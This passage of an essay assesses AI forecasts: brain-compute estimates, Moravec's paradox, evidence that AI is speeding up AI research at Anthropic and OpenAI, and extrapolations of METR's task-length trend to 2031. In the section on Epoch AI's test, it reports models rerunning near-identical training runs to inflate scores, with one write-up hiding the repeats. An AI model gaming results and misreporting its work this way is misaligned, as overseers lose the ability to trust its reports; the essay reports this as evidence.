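| Shorter range, ceiling of 10³⁵ | 3 of 5 | 60% | 30% |
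| Shorter range, computing grows only a hundredfold | 2 of 15 | 13% | 7% |
| Shorter range, computing grows ten-thousandfold | 4 of 15 | 27% | 13% |

The last row is roughly what Erdil's growth rate would give for the end of 2032.

The choice to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude matters more than any of these numbers. If Erdil had spread it evenly over the number of operations, a thousandfold increase from 10³⁰ would cover about a trillionth of the range. Orders of magnitude are the more sensible choice for somebody who has no idea of the scale, but nothing about the brain implies that each is equally likely. Researchers can reason about what to try next, which evolution couldn't do, so perhaps the lower end deserves more weight. But much of the computing in Erdil's total goes to training and running products, and it's doubtful how much of that counts as searching for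 a new algorithm.

Proof that something is possible also doesn't establish when it will happen. Birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Erdil's best reply is that the other requirements have only recently been met. Leading AI systems passed 10²⁴ operations of training only about two years before he wrote. Developers in earlier decades lacked the hardware, so their failures are weak evidence that developers will keep failing.

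Earlier forecasts from brain comparisons don't settle whether the method works. The futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 1999 and predicted human-level AI for 2029, which is still three years away. Erdil's modest defence of the method is that a comparison with the brain may be the only information available about a task that AI can't do at all. That is a good reason to use the comparison, but it gives little reason to trust the resulting percentage.

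The 10 percent is Erdil's estimate of the chance of matching the brain, not the probability of the broad forecast. The broad forecast needs only three of the eight fields to change, and AI could transform advertising or legal research with an algorithm much worse than the brain's. Erdil's argument also doesn't imply that human-level AI is close. In the podcast, he gave a median estimate of about 30 years until AI could do any job that can be done remotely.

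### Which tasks should come next

A forecaster who can't extend a trend might still be able to predict the order in which AI gains abilities. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. He explained this pattern, known as *Moravec's paradox*, by arguing that evolution has had much longer to improve perception and movement, so engineers find them harder to reproduce.

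Erdil adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, as sight and movement did. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much, so human performance at it should be easier to beat, especially where developers have plenty of training data.

Erdil suggests using differences between people as a clue to how hard a skill is to automate. People vary enormously at chess, and computers took about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the world champion. By contrast, Matthew Barnett, the other speaker in the podcast, points to assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people can do about equally well. Erdil infers that evolution has already refined the skills people share almost equally, which makes them harder to automate.

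By this reasoning, Erdil expects AI to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering and the creation of novels, music and digital art. He also expects it to do substantial parts of senior management, though people would still hold the posts for social and legal reasons. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but he thinks their jobs don't require complex perception or movement, so the paradox is little reason to expect their work to be automated late.

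Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox entirely. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it empirically, that it reflects what AI researchers choose to work on, and that it can't be used to predict which problems will be easy for AI. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation for it. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues more mildly that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are poorly aligned rather than opposite. For instance, adding two small numbers is easy for both.

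The paradox does better than the 2013 ranking in one respect, since it would have put programming ahead of truck driving. But Erdil published his list in December 2024, when models could already write code, so he gets little credit for including software. Management and plumbing are better tests because their outcomes were still unknown.

Erdil's account also implies that some ordinary office skills will come late. In the podcast he said models had improved far more slowly at planning and adapting than at mathematics. His example was Claude, Anthropic's model, which took about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game even though it had seen plenty of written guides. If carrying out a simple plan is a skill nearly everybody shares, the paradox predicts it will be hard for AI. However, these observations describe the agents of early 2025 and are weak evidence about later ones.

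### Forecasting from software and security alone

Erdil's argument implies that the existing trend in business software and computer security is a reasonable guide to how fast AI will improve there, because AI already does much of this work passably. But the trend can't show that AI will stay weak elsewhere. Somebody who studied image recognition in 2016 could have forecast its progress well and still had no reason to expect a program that writes software.

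The argument has also changed since 2016 because fewer tasks are now entirely beyond AI. Models can already do some legal research, lesson planning and medical diagnosis, though not reliably. Erdil's rule therefore favours measuring progress in law, teaching and medicine directly, instead of assuming that it will either match progress in software or stop. Completely new abilities matter more for physical work, where there is less of a track record to extrapolate from.

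AI's lack of dexterity isn't enough to support the narrow forecast. Media, law, teaching and much of engineering design require little dexterity, and changes there would be enough to meet the test of three changed fields without robots. Construction is better protected, but a forecaster who expects little change there should be able to explain what makes building work hard to automate, because AI's inability to do it in 2026 is weak support for that view.

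## The case that AI will speed up AI research

Some forecasters doubt that present trends will continue because they expect AI to speed up AI research. Much of AI developers' work is writing and running software, which models are already good at. A model that codes well can help developers build a better model, which can then help more with the next one. If the later models are also better at law, teaching and laboratory science, progress in one kind of software work could change every field.

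### How the feedback would work

The argument requires AI research to be mostly work that models can do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes this assumption, describing AI research as largely optimising complex software, running training experiments and building interfaces, much of which is software engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, and concludes that AI has automated a major component of AI research. There are many other components, though, and Epoch AI's first attempt to list the tasks involved produced more than sixty.

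AI companies are aiming for much more than coding help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Both have a commercial interest in such predictions, but their staff already rely heavily on AI. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, agents were still putting in less effort than people. But these figures measure effort, much of which may produce nothing useful.

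Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress may not accelerate. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes research 25 percent faster. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the second will take 9.6 months and the third 7.7 months. But if each needs 25 percent more research than the last, every one will take a year. If the amount of research needed grows faster than that, progress will slow even though AI keeps making research faster.

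### Why faster staff don't make progress equally fast

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a company whose researchers become twice as productive doesn't improve its models twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power developers use to train it and how well their algorithms use that power. Researchers mostly improve the algorithms. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each give a threefold gain every year, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still contributes only threefold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times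 as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster doesn't supply more of it. Cotra assumes that staff time and computing for experiments matter equally. Research output then grows with the square root of staff speed, so staff have to work four times as fast to double output. The table combines this assumption with the equal split between computing and algorithms in the example above.

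| Staff work faster by | Algorithms improve faster by | Models improve faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She therefore estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall progress would now require staff to work about ten times as fast, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve this, because large teams coordinate badly.

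Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because so few people took part and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Counting code can also mislead, because more code doesn't always mean more progress. In a discussion of an attempt by METR's Thomas Kwa to infer researchers' speed-up from Anthropic's code output, one participant describes engineers who test more product ideas than before but find good ones no more often.

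The square root is also a guess. If experiments mattered twice as much as staff time, staff would have to work 27 times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast. It would then be much harder to believe that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal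 systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks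 than other companies'.

The result also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but without it readers have to trust METR's judgment.

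There are some reasons to be wary of relying on METR. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. But it was willing to contradict Anthropic, saying in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

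### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

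One can turn the two estimates into a single figure for AI's contribution. Speed-ups multiply, so the natural way to give AI 80 percent of the credit for a doubling is to give it 80 percent of the exponent:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

Multiplying these gives 2. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates AI's contribution at 1.7. The same calculation with METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4. The bottom of that range would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

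The blogger nostalgebraist, in a reply to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that gives AI much less credit. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused an additional speed-up, we would expect the industry's best models to be improving at four times the original pace by now, but they aren't.

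This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, and it could also account for the lower estimate of 1.4 across all developers. It doesn't address the evidence Anthropic redacted. The next year should help to tell the two explanations apart, because a delayed benefit from reasoning training would leave Anthropic's new pace roughly steady, while growing help from AI should make it rise again.

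Similar doubts apply to OpenAI. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary causes explain most of the jump. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is right.

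### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expects the fastest progress, had put a 50 percent chance on this happening before 2029.

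They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
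| Extend the growth in research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming the feedback is strong | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The third method, for example, uses a series in which Anthropic's own models rated how much of the company's AI research and development AI was leading. By that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Extending a curve that steep for another year is risky even if the ratings are accurate.

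The last method simulates many possible futures and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. In the August version of the model, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues admit that the result was unlikely under their model. They looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

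A result this unlikely under a model may mean that the model was wrong, but it may also mean that the measurement is too high. METR's range goes down to 1.3, so anyone who still gives the August model some weight should suspect that the true speed-up is below 1.7. The filtered model takes 1.7 as given and relies on the few simulated futures that predicted it, so its date of February 2027 is probably the least trustworthy in the table. The other methods don't depend on that filter and still give dates before the end of 2028.

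For the narrow forecast, the figure for white-collar work matters more than the date of the automated researcher. AI capable of white-collar work could do legal research and plan lessons, and organisations would have about five years to adopt it before the end of 2032. But the 35 to 65 percent estimate covers only what AI could do, not how much organisations would use it.

### Tests of whether AI can do research

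Other researchers have tested AI systems directly on parts of AI research. The results are mixed, and they are weaker where the AI had to come up with a new idea itself.

In October, Epoch AI published a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI chose models that had not seen the paper describing this method, cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips. Each model had to come up with its own idea, write the code, run the experiments and report the results.

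OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. Its method slowed training a lot, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded invalid gains. Sol also seems to have copied existing techniques instead of inventing one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Epoch AI's full report (Owen 2026), and Owen and Bye treat this as no improvement.

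Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A company that used these models for research would have to pay people to check everything, which would offset some of the time saved.

Newer models did better but had probably been exposed to the original paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, but still did not match its performance. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several experiments went badly. This suggests that AI still has difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

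The test is limited because it compares AI with a single human success that Epoch AI picked after the fact. Most research ideas fail, so a typical human researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might not have matched the method either. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other innovations, which would show whether this one was unusually hard.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also tried to prevent models from knowing the answer in advance. They gave agents ample resources and the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because conference reviewers are overstretched and inconsistent, and because nobody knows how many AI-written papers fail for each one that a conference accepts. However, two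 questions are a very small sample, authors may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own, and the agents dated from July or earlier.

The best result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave a model a fixed research problem and asked it to design an experiment, interpret the result and choose the next one. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and took the best expert attempt on each of eight open-ended tasks as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of one advanced chip.

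Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a given score, the model would typically need about 17. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end favours the model. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much. This efficiency is especially valuable because a shortage of computing for experiments is one of the main things that could limit the feedback.

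The trend is less clear. The best models' advantage in computing efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their advantage in final score has continued to double about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Reaching a familiar level sooner saves money and computing, but models that do so may not be getting much better at going beyond that level. Forecasters who extend the 3-month trend should at least explain why they prefer it to the slower one.

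In TasteVal, people also chose the problem. Models look weaker when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, against about 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the same broad directions but were far worse at anticipating concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with an unusual but better idea would lose marks.

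These results don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research while people still choose the problems and have most of the ideas. METR itself found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The tests are stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would have to do all of these things better than the best people. But the gap could close quickly if models keep improving at their recent pace.

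### What would have to fail

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more of the research work, more work leads to more effective research, and that research produces better models. The loop could stall at any step.

AI might not take over the rest of the researchers' work. If people still have to do a tenth of it at their old speed, the staff can't work more than ten times as fast, however good AI is at the other nine tenths. On the assumptions in the earlier table, a tenfold speedup would only about double overall progress, which is roughly what METR thinks Anthropic has already reached. Going much further would require AI to do most of the remaining work, such as choosing problems and recognising when an approach has failed.

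A shortage of computing power could limit the pace of AI research instead. Davidson argues that if extra research labour has already doubled that pace without extra computing power, the strongest claims about this bottleneck must be wrong. He still thinks it could appear later, especially if the benefits of some algorithms show up only in very large training runs. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

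New ideas could also become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. The evidence on this is indirect. Davidson thinks recent progress slightly favours the view that research effort still yields good results, but says whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way". Governments or companies might also stop the feedback loop on purpose, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to.

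The forecast that AI progress will show up mainly in business software and computer security could be wrong even if progress stops accelerating. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. At twice the old pace, the six years to the end of 2032 would bring twelve years' worth of progress. But METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks and calls the link to wider abilities uncertain. The forecast could still be right after twelve years' worth of progress if most of that progress were on tasks that a computer can check.

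## Extending the trend in task length to 2031

Forecasters who expect fast progress often extend the trend in METR's measurements of time horizons. The method is simple, but over four years a small difference in the doubling time changes the answer enormously. AI also does much worse on the work that OpenAI's researchers give it than on METR's tests, so the forecast depends on the kind of task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

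METR starts by timing people on software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks behind METR's figures up to May 2026. Each task had written instructions and a program to score the result, and typically about four software engineers attempted it. METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid times, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

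METR then gave each model the same instructions and let it work alone, usually several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the time the task takes a person, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which both sides of the equation equal zero. METR calculates the 80 percent horizon from the same curve.

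METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply a β of about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 36 percent of tasks that take a person four and a half hours and 24 percent of those that take nine.

A model mostly solves a given task every time or never, so a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts would have ended in all successes or all failures. In fact 83 percent did. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if the model had an even chance on every task, but this consistency lets a company learn which tasks to hand over.

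### The results of November 2026

By early 2026 METR's test tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. In February METR noted that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's first estimate for that model was 14.5 hours at a 50 percent success rate and just over an hour at 80 percent.

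METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The times for humans to complete the tasks are less reliable than before because most are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Models did worse on a few tasks METR added that need judgement.

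The November figure isn't directly comparable with the February one because the tasks had changed, and the February figure was very uncertain. Taken at face value, a rise from 12 to 27 hours in about nine months implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, twice as long as METR's estimate. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its range, the doubling time would be under four months.

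For work such as payroll, the 80 percent horizon matters more. GPT-5's was about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about a fourteenth. If those ratios hold, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of between two and five hours.

The slope also depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about six months (185 days) in 2024 and four and a half months (135 days) in 2025. Progress on this measure has therefore sped up for two years, although Epoch AI found similar accelerations mainly in programming and mathematics.

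### The projection to January 2031

January 2031 is about 50 months after METR's November report. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and keeps doubling at a constant rate, the two most common doubling times give:

27 × 2^(50/3.6) ≈ 410,000 hours

27 × 2^(50/7) ≈ 3,800 hours

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so the first figure is about 205 work-years and the second about 1.9. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, another common estimate of the recent pace, and shows when the horizon would reach a month and a year of one person's work.

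| Doubling time | Horizon in January 2031 | Reaches one work-month | Reaches one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 205 work-years | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 78 work-years | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 7 months | 1.9 work-years | June 2028 | July 2030 |

The fastest and slowest projections for 2031 differ by a factor of more than 100, but their dates for reaching a given horizon differ much less. Even if progress slowed now to its long-run average, AI would have a 50 percent horizon of a full work-year by the middle of 2030. Anyone who expects AI to do only slightly larger software tasks in 2031 therefore needs a reason to think that the trend will break or that these horizons overstate what AI can do at work.

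It's hard to know what a horizon of 205 work-years would mean. A job of that size would keep forty people busy for about five years, so nobody can time one person doing it. Much of the job would also consist of shorter tasks, so a model with a horizon of a few months might manage it all if it could divide up the work and check the parts.

Nguyen and Fithian have a more technical doubt. They estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours, about the longest in the set they studied, will follow the earlier pattern. Longer tasks might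 include another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

### A curve that levels off

Few technologies improve exponentially forever. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a sigmoid at least as well as an exponential. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply, then flattens below a ceiling, with the fastest growth halfway up. Their fit to the best models released up to November 2025 put that halfway point at 6 June 2025, so growth should already have been slowing.

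METR's early figures for the best models around that date ranged from an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April, to an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The predicted ceiling is twice as high, between three and four hours. Cotra reports that by January the longest measured horizon was already about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the data that Ge and colleagues used. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, and METR's November figure is about seven times as high, so the simple sigmoid was wrong.

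Ge and colleagues reported that the sigmoid's squared error on past data was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential curve. But they measured the error in units of time, while METR fits the logarithm of time. In units of time, an error on a recent model with a long horizon counts far more than an error on an old one, so a sigmoid could score well by matching the last few models. This illustrates how little a close fit to fifteen models can show about the next one.

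The second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and a boost from reasoning training, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated steepest points were in November 2024 for basic ability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A sigmoid can at most double after its steepest point, so the horizon could grow at most fourfold after June 2026, and probably much less because basic ability would already be near its ceiling. At the pace METR currently measures, a fourfold rise takes just over seven months. If the trend continues well into 2027, this model will also be wrong. METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown, but they came only five months after the predicted turning point.

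Ge and colleagues didn't intend either curve as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their more lasting point is that growth may have looked exponential because developers kept finding new techniques, each of which gave a burst of progress and then ran out. If so, extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding new ones. That may be reasonable given the last decade, but METR's data can't guarantee it.

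It's easy to draw a new sigmoid that fits the data so far. If its steepest point were November 2026, task length would level off at 54 hours, and AI in 2031 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about seven working days. But the data don't favour that date over 2028 or 2030. A forecaster who expects levelling off has to say what will run out, such as money, computing power or new ideas.

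### From long tasks to a digital worker

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that the length of coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. It extends this and other trends to conclude that AI will become a general-purpose "digital worker", able to do most jobs that people can do on a computer, by the early 2030s.

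80,000 Hours supports the extrapolation by pointing to four drivers of progress that it expects to continue until at least 2028: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more time for models to think, and software that helps them work through many steps. Computing power for training has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective every year, so effective computing grows about twelvefold a year. By around 2028, developers could train a model with 300,000 times as much effective computing as GPT-4. That increase would be as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4.

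Extending the trend from software to most office work requires a further argument. 80,000 Hours expects reinforcement learning to keep working well where a computer can check the answer. For other work, it relies on two weaker mechanisms. First, models seem to learn general ways of thinking from checkable problems. OpenAI's o1, for example, improved at legal reasoning, apparently without being trained on it. Second, developers can use AI to grade answers, since judging a business strategy is easier than devising one. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is improving quickly in most fields, though from a lower starting point than in coding. It also accepts that AI might never cope with long, poorly defined work and might remain a tool.

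Its own account gives a reason to expect slower growth before 2030. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so developers could increase it very quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only as fast as the total. If that early increase cut the doubling time from seven months to four, the doubling time should start to lengthen again. It hadn't by November, although faster research, with or without help from AI, could be offsetting the slower growth in computing power.

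80,000 Hours also expects limits on money and research staff to start to constrain AI progress around 2030. It reasons that by then either AI will be able to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. A slowdown in 2030 would come too late to change the projection to January 2031 much. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have passed a work-year more than a year earlier.

The weakest step in this extrapolation is from long software tasks to whole jobs. An accountant's year consists mostly of small tasks, hundreds of them, with interruptions, colleagues who change their minds and information that nobody wrote down. A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks might handle all this, but METR's tasks don't test it.

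### What happens to work that people delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company's agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. It reports that agents working without any help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Both are technical work at an AI company, where the narrow forecast expects AI to do best. A single horizon for "software" therefore hides large differences between tasks that may look similar to outsiders.

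Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction in a day can still save a lot of time, so the figures for unaided success understate how useful agents are, though they are the right ones for judging whether a person can leave an agent alone.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses these records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that METR's trend is badly misleading. He estimates that agents have an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's delegated tasks and about 9 minutes on Google's. He compares these figures with a projected frontier of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the projections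 between June and October.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Researchers need tests that a program can score, which excludes much messy real work. METR shares some of this concern, and Naam credits it with trying to improve its tests. He thinks forecasters did their best when no records of real work existed, but should change their forecasts now that some exist.

### How large the gap is

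The ratio of 133 combines several differences, and only some of them are between benchmarks and real work.

Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, so it is not a METR measurement. It is almost the same as METR's figure of 27 hours in November, but METR's is for 50 percent success and Naam's is for 80. The rough estimate above puts the best public models' 80 percent horizon at two to five hours, which is still 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

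The projected frontier is also higher than the scores of the models OpenAI's researchers were using. When Naam compares each company's records with the projection for its own models, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. This comparison is a fairer test of whether benchmark horizons overstate what a given model can do at work.

The gap is smaller still at 50 percent success. A logistic curve through Naam's 80 percent success at 12 minutes and OpenAI's 46 percent at around three hours gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours. METR's figure for the best public models is about 13 times as long. Most of the disagreement is therefore about reliability. On delegated work, agents complete quite a lot of long tasks but also fail a surprising number of short ones.

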